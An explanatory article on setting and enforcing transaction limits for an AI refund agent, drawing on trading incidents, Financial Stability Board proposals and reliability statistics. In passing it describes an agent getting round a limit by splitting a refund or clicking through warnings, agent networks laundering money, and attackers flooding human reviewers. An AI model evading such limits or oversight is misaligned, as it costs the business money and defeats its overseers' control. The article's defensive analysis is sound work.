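Synthetic data can't show the retailer how the refund agent will treat real customers, so eventually the agent has to pay out real money. A transaction limit caps what an agent may commit. By setting one, the retailer accepts that some refunds will be wrong and decides beforehand how much they can cost.

An agent can cost the retailer money without making a payment, for instance by issuing store credit or ordering a replacement from the warehouse. If the $100 limit covers only card refunds, the agent can't refund $450 for a leaking coffee machine, but it can still send the customer a new one. The retailer should apply the limit to everything of value that the agent can give away, and enforce it outside the AI model.

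### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a ceiling on each transaction. The other kinds mostly exist because of what that ceiling misses.

| Kind of limit | Example for the refund agent | What it stops | A way past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No refund above $100 | A single large mistake | Several refunds of $90 |
| Per period | No more than $2,000 a day | A rapid run of mistakes | Small losses that go on for months |
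| Per recipient | No more than $150 to one customer in 30 days | Repeated payments to the same person | A customer with several accounts |
| Per type of action | Refunds only to the card that paid for the order | Money sent to a stranger's account | A wrong refund to the right card |
| In total across all agents | No more than $5,000 a day for all agents together | Separate limits that add up to a large sum | An agent that nobody included in the total |

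Software can apply these limits only if someone defines their terms precisely. A "day" might mean a calendar day or the previous 24 hours. If the total resets at midnight, a faulty agent could pay $2,000 at 11.55 p.m. and another $2,000 ten minutes later. A rolling 24-hour limit would block the second $2,000.

"Recipient" is harder to define, because one person can open five accounts with five email addresses. The retailer could count refunds by payment card or delivery address instead, but then students who share a house might use up each other's allowance.

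A limit on a type of action can also be zero. The retailer might let the agent refund the original card but never pay into a bank account that the customer names in a message.

### Calculating the exposure

Exposure is the most the retailer can lose before someone notices a fault and stops the agent. For limits that apply to each day:

*Exposure = the most the agent can commit in a day × the number of days until someone stops it*

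Without a reduced limit, the agent could refund all 1,000 of the day's requests at $2,000 each, a total of $2,000,000. This figure assumes that the payment service rejects anything above the largest legitimate refund and pays each request only once. If it does neither, the retailer can't calculate a maximum.

A $100 cap on each refund reduces the worst day to $100,000. Adding a daily total of $2,000 reduces it to $2,000.

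| Limits in force | Worst day | Worst case over three days |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per refund | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| $100 per refund | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $100 per refund and $2,000 a day | $2,000 | $6,000 |

The last figure depends on how the retailer counts days. A fault that starts at noon on Monday and lasts 72 hours spans four calendar days, so a total that resets at midnight would allow a loss of $8,000. A rolling limit would cap the loss at $6,000.

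A good month doesn't rule out the worst case for an agent that makes about ten mistakes a day, because the same model and software handle every request and one fault can affect them all. If the mistakes were independent, the agent would make more than 30 in a day less than once in a million days. But suppose an update makes the agent read prices stored in cents as dollars. It would then try to refund $1,500 to every customer who requested a refund for a $15 mug.

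#### What the limits leave unchanged

A transaction limit doesn't make the agent more accurate, so ten $40 mistakes a day still cost the retailer $400 under the $100 cap.

The $2,000 daily total reduces this ordinary loss only by reducing the agent's work. At an average of $40, the agent reaches the total after about 50 refunds. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, it makes a mistake about every two days and loses an average of $20 a day, which is 95% less than it would lose without the daily total, because it issues 95% fewer refunds.

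The other 950 requests go to the clerks. At three minutes each, these take 47.5 hours a day instead of 50, and the retailer still needs seven clerks. So the $2,000 total protects the retailer very well against a disaster but saves almost no labour. The retailer also learns about the agent more slowly because so few refunds are completed.

These limits also don't cap losses from wrong refusals. An agent that rejects every request commits the retailer to nothing, so it stays within any limit while the retailer loses customers.

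#### Choosing the figure

The retailer can set its daily limit by dividing the loss it could tolerate by the number of days a fault might run. Suppose it could tolerate losing $10,000, and a fault might run for four days because nobody reads the payment log over a weekend. The limit is then $2,500 a day. If the retailer pays someone to check the log every day and can always stop the agent within 24 hours, the limit rises to $10,000 a day, which is enough for 250 ordinary refunds. Faster detection therefore lets the agent do more work without increasing the possible loss.

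Checking a sample of refunds speeds up detection of some faults much more than others. If staff check a random 5% and every refund is wrong, the first one they check may reveal the problem. If ten of a day's 1,000 refunds are wrong, staff have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one of them, and they might reasonably treat it as an isolated mistake.

The limit can also serve as an alarm, but not if the agent reaches it every day. With a $2,000 total, the agent reaches the limit on normal days as well as disastrous ones, so the retailer learns more from how many refunds it took to get there. About 50 is normal, while 20 means that every refund was for the full $100.

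### What gets past a limit

#### Splitting

An agent could split a rejected $450 refund into five of $90 without malicious intent, simply to resolve the customer's complaint. Payment processors may allow this. According to Stripe's documentation, a merchant can issue multiple partial refunds until the full payment has been returned. The retailer therefore has to track the total refunded on each order itself.

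Customers can split claims too. Someone who learns about the $100 ceiling may return a $450 order one item at a time, or claim $95 for a different item each week. The retailer can look for an unusual number of refunds just below the ceiling. It should compare them with refunds from before it deployed the agent, because a shop that sells many things for $99 will always have a cluster there.

Some splitting is invisible to any one company. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation on AI, warns that agent activity can look low-risk to each institution but be high-risk in aggregate. The response describes networks of agents that launder money by moving it through many accounts, partly by using disposable sub-agents. It describes what adversaries could do, so it is better evidence of a gap in the limits than of how often anyone exploits it. A retailer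 has a milder version of the problem, since it can't see that a customer has claimed for the same kind of broken kettle at six other shops.

#### Several agents with separate limits

Retailers often run several copies of an agent at once to keep up with demand. If each of ten copies has its own $2,000 daily refund limit, the retailer could lose up to $20,000 in a day. This exposure may grow without anyone deciding to increase it, for example when the software starts extra copies during a sale. The retailer can avoid this by setting the limit on the account that funds the refunds, so that all the copies share it.

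A shared total can still fail if several copies check it at the same moment. Clerks rarely work fast enough to expose this fault, but software easily can. Suppose the agents have paid $1,900 of the $2,000, and 20 copies each check whether there is room for another $100 refund. If the payment service approves all 20 before recording any of them, the day's total reaches $3,900. The service has to reserve the money as part of the check, so that the first copy gets the last $100 and the service refuses the other 19.

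#### The same mistake, repeated

A small mistake can recur for months under a limit designed for emergencies. Suppose the retailer has raised the daily refund limit to $50,000. Genuine refunds come to less than $40,000 a day, and the agent also issues ten wrong refunds a day, totaling $400. The combined total stays well below the limit, and after a year the retailer has lost $146,000.

A daily limit can't cap the total loss from a fault, because exposure grows every day the fault goes unnoticed. One remedy is to give the agent a fixed budget that doesn't refill, perhaps $500,000, and have someone review a sample of refunds before approving another budget. At about $40,000 in refunds a day, reviews would happen roughly every two weeks. They would help only if the reviewer examined the refunds carefully.

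#### Harm that isn't counted in money

Suppose an impostor writes to the retailer, "I've lost access to my old email, please change it to this one." The agent makes the change, and the impostor resets the password and takes over the account, including its order history, home address and perhaps a saved card. The agent has committed $0, so every limit in the table allows the change.

The Financial Stability Board distinguishes an AI system's materiality, meaning its importance to the institution, from its risk. An agent that performs an unimportant task may still have access to a lot of sensitive data and could cause significant harm by acting outside its boundaries. The size of an agent's payments is therefore a poor measure of its risk.

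The retailer could also limit the agent's access to customer records, letting it open only the record of the customer it is dealing with and no more than 30 records an hour. That would at least prevent a faulty or hijacked agent from copying the whole customer database overnight. The board suggests watching for agents that query databases they don't need or read customer records more widely than the task requires.

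Limiting the number of actions works less well when a single action can do serious harm. A limit of five email changes a day could still let an impostor take over a customer's account, and even one takeover is a serious failure for the account's owner. The retailer would do better to set the limit for such actions at zero and send the requests to trained staff, who would still need a reliable way to check the customer's identity.

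### Lessons from algorithmic trading

Financial firms let software commit large sums without a person's approval long before they had AI agents. Trading algorithms follow rules that programmers wrote, whereas AI agents plan their own steps. But trading algorithms also act quickly and repeatedly with real money, so regulators had to deal with many of the same questions about limits.

#### The European rule

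The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which began to apply in January 2018, requires investment firms to set limits on a trading algorithm before deploying it. The limits, listed in an article on the "controlled deployment of algorithms", apply to the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of trading venues it sends orders to.

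The rule doesn't prescribe the amounts, but it is a useful model because it makes firms limit several things at once. An algorithm with a cap on the value of each order could still send too many orders, and one with caps on both the value and number of orders could still build up a dangerous position over several days. For the refund agent, the equivalent limits would cover the kinds of product it handles, the size and number of its refunds, their running total, and the ways it can pay.

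Another article of the regulation limits repeated mistakes by requiring firms to have a control that counts how many times an algorithm has applied the same strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches the algorithm off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The retailer could similarly stop its agent after, say, 30 refunds in a row for the same product. The refunds might be correct, for example if a batch of kettles was faulty, but a person should probably still know about them.

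#### Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how in an order against the firm in October 2013.

Knight had written new code for the program that sent its customers' orders to the market, and a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using years before but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched the old function back on. That function broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the original. But Knight had since moved the code that counted how much of the order had been filled, so the function kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

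While processing 212 customer orders, the program sent millions of smaller orders into the market. These led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. The loss accumulated over many trades, so a cap on the size of each order would have done little to contain it.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control that would block further orders. The firm relied on people to watch its positions on a screen that didn't display the limit or raise an alarm when the account passed it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars.

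The SEC also found that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the program with the orders that had entered it. The retailer could easily compare refunds issued with refunds requested. If customers have made 300 refund requests by noon and the agent has issued 900 refunds, something is wrong, even if each refund is only $20.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Knight was losing around $10 million a minute and needed a way to stop the program before understanding the fault, but its staff were trying to do both at once.

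The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers with market access to have controls that prevent orders above set credit or capital thresholds. The SEC's order is strong evidence that setting a limit without enforcing it doesn't contain a loss. It can't show how much an enforced $2 million ceiling would have saved, because Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought before reaching the ceiling.

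#### Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a human trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered the figure in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, described the incident in notices published in May 2024.

Citigroup had both hard blocks, which reject an order outright, and warnings, which a trader can override. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in portions before the trader cancelled the order.

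The trader had also received a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, and could dismiss all the warnings without scrolling down. The regulators criticised this design and the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the entire basket. Citigroup's blocks had stopped more than half of the mistaken order by value, but the sales that went through were about 24 times what the trader had intended. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

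A warning may be even less effective for an AI agent. If the payment service responds to a $450 refund with "This exceeds the usual amount. Confirm?", the agent can confirm, perhaps because that is the quickest way to complete its task. The payment service should therefore send the warning to a person and hold the payment until that person answers.

Hard blocks can also stop legitimate actions that are unusual. If the retailer recalls a dangerous heater, it will want to pay hundreds of refunds in a day, and a $2,000 total would stop it after the first few dozen. In trading, the European regulation lets a firm release an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. The retailer could similarly give a manager a separate credential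 for raising the total, which the agent must never be able to access.

### Limits in payment products

Some payment companies already sell the kinds of limit a new agent needs. Stripe Issuing lets a business create payment cards, including virtual ones it can give to an AI agent. According to Stripe's documentation, the business can cap each purchase or the total spent in a day, week, month, year or the card's lifetime. It can also allow or block categories of merchant, such as airlines.

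The lifetime cap suits a trial because a business can never lose more than about $500 on a card capped at $500, however long a fault goes unnoticed. Stripe also lets a business set a limit for a cardholder that applies across all of that cardholder's cards. This keeps the agents' separate limits from adding up to a larger total, provided the business registers their cards under one cardholder rather than creating a new cardholder for each agent.

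The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025 for purchases through AI agents, uses a narrower permission. The merchant's payment company receives a token instead of a reusable card number. The token specifies a maximum amount and currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. A thief can't use the token at another merchant or after it expires. But each token covers only one purchase, so someone still has to limit how many tokens an agent can obtain in a day.

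These products limit spending, but the refund agent returns money the retailer has already received. The retailer would therefore have to enforce its $100 ceiling and daily total in its own payment service or at a checkpoint in front of that service.

### The Financial Stability Board's proposals

The Financial Stability Board's consultation report of June 2026 suggests several controls for agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It suggests requiring a person's approval for transactions above a certain value, and dual authorisation, in which two people have to agree. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment, and keeping an audit trail of each agent's actions.

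The retailer could combine these controls according to the size of the refund. The agent might pay refunds up to $100 itself, while one clerk approves those above $100 and up to $1,000, and two clerks approve anything larger. The agent would then act alone on small refunds and, if the clerks make the payments, be in recommendation-only operation for large ones. The board doesn't suggest what the thresholds should be. A second approver helps less if each clerk assumes that the other has checked the claim.

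Attackers can also exploit the approval step. Stephen T points out that they could flood reviewers with harmless-looking requests until the reviewers approve by reflex, then send a harmful one. Capping the number of approval requests from each customer would make this harder, and would be less likely to inconvenience honest customers than lowering the cap on the amount.

The board describes an emergency "kill switch" that can shut an AI system down completely or hand its work back to people in stages. The gradual version might suit a refund agent with a rising error rate, because the retailer could first cut the agent's limit from $100 to $20. Only a complete shutdown would have been quick enough for a fault like Knight's.

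In the report's strictest example, a financial institution bars a new agent from all financial transactions until it has tested the agent further. The agent handles some operational tasks and is paired with a language model that supplies information about which steps to take. Because the model's output is partly random, the agent might duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or try to work outside its permitted range. In some of the further tests, reviewers try to persuade the agent to exceed its limits. Meanwhile, staff regularly check a sample of the agent's activities.

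This is a cautious way to begin, because duplicating a task that would often be harmless in a filing system can be expensive in a payment system. But the example appears in an annex on explainability (how well people can understand an AI system's output) and sets no test result that would end the ban. The report is also not binding. The board calls its recommendations a menu and expects institutions to apply them in proportion to the size and risk of their activities.

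The board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the board strengthened its recommendations on agents and called for closer human oversight where the risk is higher. Under the guidance, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

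A trigger based on risk can catch cases that a trigger based on value misses. The retailer's agent might have to ask a clerk whenever a customer wants the money on a different card, has changed their address that week or has already had two refunds that month, even if the claim is for only $30. Such triggers would also cover the email change that costs $0. But they are harder to get right than a $100 ceiling, because someone has to think of each warning sign beforehand and each added trigger sends more cases to the clerks.

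The board also dropped a recommendation from its June draft that institutions treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to the Express Tribune, the final guidance warns instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". This is a good reason not to give an agent the same spending limit as an employee without changing it. A clerk with a $100 limit usually understands that issuing five $90 refunds would defeat the limit's purpose, and would expect to get in trouble for trying it. For an agent, the retailer has to write the limit so that it explicitly rules out such workarounds.

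Limits on the paying side may not be enough once customers also have agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investments at speed and scale. In November 2026, it asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Firms also need a way to recognise an agent and establish what its owner has allowed it to do.

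The retailer might face the same question about refunds. A customer's agent could file an $8 claim for every slightly late delivery in the past two years, and each claim would arguably be valid. A limit per customer would contain the cost, but some customers would be entitled to more than the limit, so the retailer would need clerks to handle the remaining claims.

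## What restricted operation can show about later behaviour

Suppose the refund agent works for a month under its $100 ceiling and $2,000 daily total, nobody finds a wrong refund, and the retailer wants to raise the limits. How much the clean month proves depends partly on how many refunds the agent made and whether it will face the same conditions once it has more authority.

### Counting clean cases

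If n independent cases pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To see why, call the true failure rate p. One case passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

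Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

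The retailer needs about 3,000 refunds without an error to show that its agent's error rate is below one in 1,000. That takes three days at 1,000 refunds a day, but 60 days at the 50 a day that the daily cap allows. A high error rate can be detected much sooner. An agent with an error rate of one in 100 has a 95% chance of making at least one error within 300 refunds, which take six days under the cap.

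Requiring 3,000 refunds without an error will also fail some good agents. An agent that averages one error in 2,000 refunds, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22% of the time. The retailer can allow for this by planning a longer trial, since one error in about 4,700 refunds supports the same conclusion as none in 3,000. It should set the length of the trial beforehand, because extending a trial until the record looks good makes the estimated upper limit on the error rate too low.

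The agent in this example errs on 1% of requests, so it will make about 30 errors in 3,000 refunds. The retailer can then estimate that the error rate is between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. The 3/n rule is more useful for rarer and more serious failures, such as sending money to a stranger, where the retailer hopes to see none.

A lower confidence level takes less time to reach. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact upper limit on an event's rate, after n cases without the event, as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.10 for 90%. In the paper's example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. At 90% confidence,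 the retailer would need about 2,300 clean refunds, which saves it two weeks.

The upper limit is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious upper limit can lead to poor decisions. They prefer to combine the record with everything else that is known. A retailer that plans for one serious failure in every 1,000 refunds might keep paying seven clerks to guard against failures that almost never happen.

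None of this covers refunds above the cap. The agent hasn't made any, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit. The retailer can collect some evidence by letting the agent recommend larger refunds while clerks decide on them. If 100 requests a day are for more than $100, the retailer will have 3,000 recommendations after 30 days.

### From restricted to full operation

To conclude from a clean record under restrictions that the agent will rarely fail without them, the retailer has to accept five premises:

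1. The cases are representative of those the agent will handle later.
2. Staff notice and record the agent's errors.
3. The model, tools and instructions stay the same.
4. The agent behaves the same way with more authority.
5. Failures are independent of one another.

#### Representative cases

If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent may use it up on the first 50 overnight refunds and leave the rest of the day to the clerks. Its record would then cover only customers who ask for refunds at night. The retailer can avoid this by choosing the agent's cases at random throughout the day. Seasons are harder to sample, since a trial from February to April includes no Christmas returns. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, similarly warn against using a vehicle's summer record to predict its safety in winter.

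Evidence from one setting can still increase confidence in a system after it moves to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, a cautious assessor would be 84.4% confident in the vehicle if it had no earlier record. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises that confidence to about 89.9%, and further old evidence adds little.

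But the calculation depends on having good reason to believe that the new setting is no harder than the old one. A retailer that raises its agent's refund limit from $40 to $2,000 has reason to believe the opposite, because larger sums attract more determined fraudsters.

#### Errors that nobody notices

A clean record may only mean that nobody looked closely. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises researchers who combine medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm before interpreting its report of no harm.

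The retailer can quantify this weakness. If staff notice a share c of the errors and find none in n refunds, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(c × n). Clerks who catch 30% of errors and find none in 3,000 refunds have shown only that the rate is below about 1 in 300. They would need 10,000 refunds without a detected error to show that it is below about 1 in 1,000.

The best remedy is to count only refunds that a supervisor has rechecked from scratch. Rechecking 3,000 refunds at six minutes each takes 300 hours, which is a lot of work but possible. The retailer can estimate c with less work by planting errors. It should also wait a few weeks before counting a case as error-free, since some customers complain late. Refusals should be rechecked as well as payments.

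#### An unchanged agent

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same team at Australia's Gradient Institute, points out that rewording an agent's prompt or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent. Suppliers also replace models. If the retailer's supplier does so every month, the capped agent makes only about 1,500 refunds before the count restarts, and the retailer can never show a rate below 1 in 500.

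Lifting the restriction may change the agent. If the $100 limit appears in the agent's instructions, the retailer has to edit those instructions to raise the limit. Keeping the limit only in the payment service avoids that edit, but the agent will then attempt more refunds that the service rejects.

According to Bishop and colleagues, developers can count the old version's record towards the new one if they can show convincingly that the change didn't make the system less safe. Any error will then make the new version look less safe than it is. But it is difficult to show that a change to an AI model was safe because, as Bishop and colleagues caution, repairs to machine-learning systems may just make the failure rate rise and fall, without lasting improvement. The retailer can rerun its synthetic test after each update, but this will reveal only the kinds of decline the test covers.

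#### More authority

Under the $100 limit, the agent passes a $450 claim to staff. Once the limit is gone, it has to judge the claim itself, and nothing in its record shows that it can. Reid and colleagues warn that a simulation with few available actions may hide an agent's inability to choose when and how to use a larger set of tools. They give no measurement of this effect, but it is plausible. Other people may also change their behaviour. For example, fraudsters who ignored an agent that could pay $100 may target one that can pay $2,000.

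The retailer can raise the limit in small steps. An increase from $100 to $200 relies on evidence from fairly similar refunds, while a jump to $2,000 relies on evidence from refunds a twentieth of the size. Small steps make earlier refunds a better guide to the agent's judgement at the new limit, but they do little to stop a fraudster who waits for the higher limit.

#### Independent failures

The 3/n rule is valid only if the cases are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities. Suppose refunds come in batches of ten almost identical claims, and the agent gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. Then 3,000 correct refunds count as only 300 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 100.

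Bishop and colleagues regard independence as a tolerable approximation when failures are rare. That is reasonable for vehicles on separate trips, but less so for an agent that may misread every price after one change to a database. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long enough run of successes can eventually reduce assessors' confidence that software meets its target, if they reason cautiously and doubt that their tests are independent. Strongly linked tests can produce such a run even from unreliable software. The exception is software that might be entirely free of faults, where further successes can't reduce confidence but it levels off below 100%.

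The retailer can weaken the links between the agent's cases by spreading them across products, customers and days. It can also count each batch of near-identical claims as a single case.

### Recorded cases and live ones

Shadow mode lets the retailer collect cases quickly without risking any money. The agent can process all 1,000 requests a day, including those for $2,000, which gives 3,000 cases in three days. But nobody carries out the agent's actions, so the retailer can't observe what effects they would have had.

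An error that takes several steps can't develop past the first, because, as in a replay of past cases, the customer can't answer a question that only the agent would have asked. If the agent would have asked for a photograph, the retailer can't find out whether the agent would have accepted a picture of a different kettle, or treated the customer's annoyed reply as a second claim and paid twice.

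Those errors may be common. If a refund takes ten steps and the agent chooses each one correctly 99% of the time, it looks 99% accurate when the retailer compares it with the clerks' records step by step, but only about 90% of refunds would be free of wrong steps. A wrong step may also put the agent in a situation that the clerks' records don't contain. Shadow mode can't show whether the agent would then do worse or notice the mistake and recover.

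Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem years before companies let AI agents handle refunds. In open-loop testing, they compare a model's choices with those of a human driver on recorded drives. In closed-loop testing, the model drives on a road or in a simulator, so each action changes what it sees next. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical errors on recordings could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Choosing better recordings and measures made the open-loop scores a significantly better guide to driving quality.

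*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons for the disagreement. A recording contains only situations that a human driver got into, so it can't show how a model would deal with the results of its own driving. Tests on recordings also tend to penalise valid alternatives to what the human did and to leave out other drivers' reactions. According to *LaWanle* (2026), a model trained to copy human drivers compounds its errors once it strays from the situations they were in.

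The same weaknesses affect the retailer's comparison. If the agent would have sent a new kettle but the clerk refunded $40, the comparison counts this as a disagreement, even though the customer might have preferred the kettle.

Testing on recordings has improved since 2018. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it as unclear whether current practice reflected performance on the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) then found a correlation of 0.90 between a newer score on recordings and a score for driving in a simulator. The match isn't perfect, probably because the recorded test covers only four seconds at a time. The test overrates cautious driving because a hesitant car can look fine for four seconds and then miss a green light, and such delays add up over a route lasting several minutes.

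A refund agent could hesitate in the same way. Asking for one more photograph looks harmless when steps are compared one at a time, but an honest customer may give up at the third request.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* also cites work by the driverless-car company Waymo, in which models' scores on recordings predicted their failure rates when driving fairly consistently within one design, but not across designs. If that carries over to agents, a retailer can put more trust in shadow mode when comparing two versions of one agent than when comparing agents from different suppliers.

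### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers call shadow mode a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. In its first test, on images held back from training, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

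The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and included 523 kidney examinations from 150 patients. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

| Test of the image-only model | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys it identified | Unobstructed kidneys it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images held back from the training set | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
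| First silent trial, after correcting the image format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The patients in the silent trial were younger, and more of their obstructions were on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance. The original test couldn't have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

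This fault resembles the refund agent's misreading of cents as dollars, and a silent trial is a very good way to find such errors. The corrected result on the first trial is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same images to find the correction. The second trial is a fairer test because it used new patients, but even there the model wrongly flagged almost half of the unobstructed kidneys.

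Neither trial could show what clinicians would do with the predictions. *AI as an intervention* accepts silent trials as a safe way to see how a model performs in conditions unlike those of its training, but argues that the ideal evaluation measures what happens to patients, which requires clinicians to act on the output.

Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no formal guidelines and huge variation in how researchers conducted the trials. Some trials reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also describes silent trials as a useful but not yet standardised step between testing on past data and live use. Melissa McCradden, who worked on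 both the Toronto trial and the Adelaide review, wants hospitals to make silent trials mandatory before they adopt AI tools.

### When a pilot has too much help

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing for systems of AI agents, each exposing the organisation to more possible harm than the last. Developers start with simplified simulations, then move to an isolated but realistic test environment. Next they run a small real-world pilot with extra human oversight, and finally they deploy the system fully and monitor it. If the results of two stages disagree, developers should find out why before going further.

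Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations. The refund agent's estimated error rate in the synthetic test was 0.96%, so a factor of three would give about 2.9%, or 29 wrong refunds a day. They don't say how to choose the factor, but a pilot can help. If the agent errs on 2% of real refunds, the synthetic test understated its error rate by about half, which gives the retailer a rough idea of how far to trust the next synthetic test.

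In a footnote, they warn that a pilot may involve more human help than the organisation plans to provide later, which can hide problems. They are concerned with coordination between several agents, but a single agent can benefit from the same help. Suppose two clerks watch the refund agent make 50 refunds a day. One notices that the agent is about to refund a kettle that the warehouse hasn't received, and phones the warehouse to sort it out. The retailer's log shows a correct refund. At 1,000 refunds a day nobody makes that call, and the error rate rises although the agent hasn't changed.

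The retailer needs close attention to notice errors, but that attention also prevents them. Supervisors could instead recheck refunds after the agent has paid them, which the retailer can afford because of the $100 cap. If clerks step in, they should record it as a failure of the agent. The retailer can also withdraw the extra help while keeping the cap, to see the effect of less supervision before larger sums are at stake.

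### Building confidence from early use

Some failure rates are too low to establish by counting failures. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a self-driving car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. They suggest the more modest aim of showing that a system will probably get through a specific amount of future use without a mishap. If it does, that use becomes evidence that it will get through a further, larger amount.

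The method starts from what people believed before the system went into use. In an example from Strigini's (2025) workshop slides, an assessor is 90% sure of an argument that a system has a mishap only once in 10 million missions, but allows a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

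Operating without mishaps reduces that doubt quickly. A system with a mishap rate of 1 in 100 has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 missions without one. By Bayes' theorem, 300 mishap-free missions lower the probability that the argument is wrong from 10% to about 0.5%, and the risk of a mishap on the next mission to about 1 in 18,000.

But a hidden fault might be much rarer than 1 in 100, in which case 300 missions would say little about it. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask assessors for a single number, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all, and assume the worst about the rest. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. They call the amount of future use that the evidence supports the "confidence horizon" and express it as a multiple of past use. For 95% confidence that no mishap will occur, the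 required starting beliefs are:

| Future use, as a multiple of clean past use | Required prior probability that the system is faultless |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row, the assessor has to start out as confident as they end up, so the clean record adds almost nothing. It adds much more to modest predictions. An assessor who starts out 82% sure can, after the clean record, be 95% sure that the agent will get through the same amount of use again without a failure.

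The horizon is measured in uses, so it covers less time as use increases. If the retailer has 3,000 clean refunds and a prior probability of 92%, it can be 95% confident about the next 15,000, which take 300 days at 50 refunds a day but only 15 days at 1,000 a day. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon drops to ten months, but it stays above about 15 months if the company adds only three a month for the first year.

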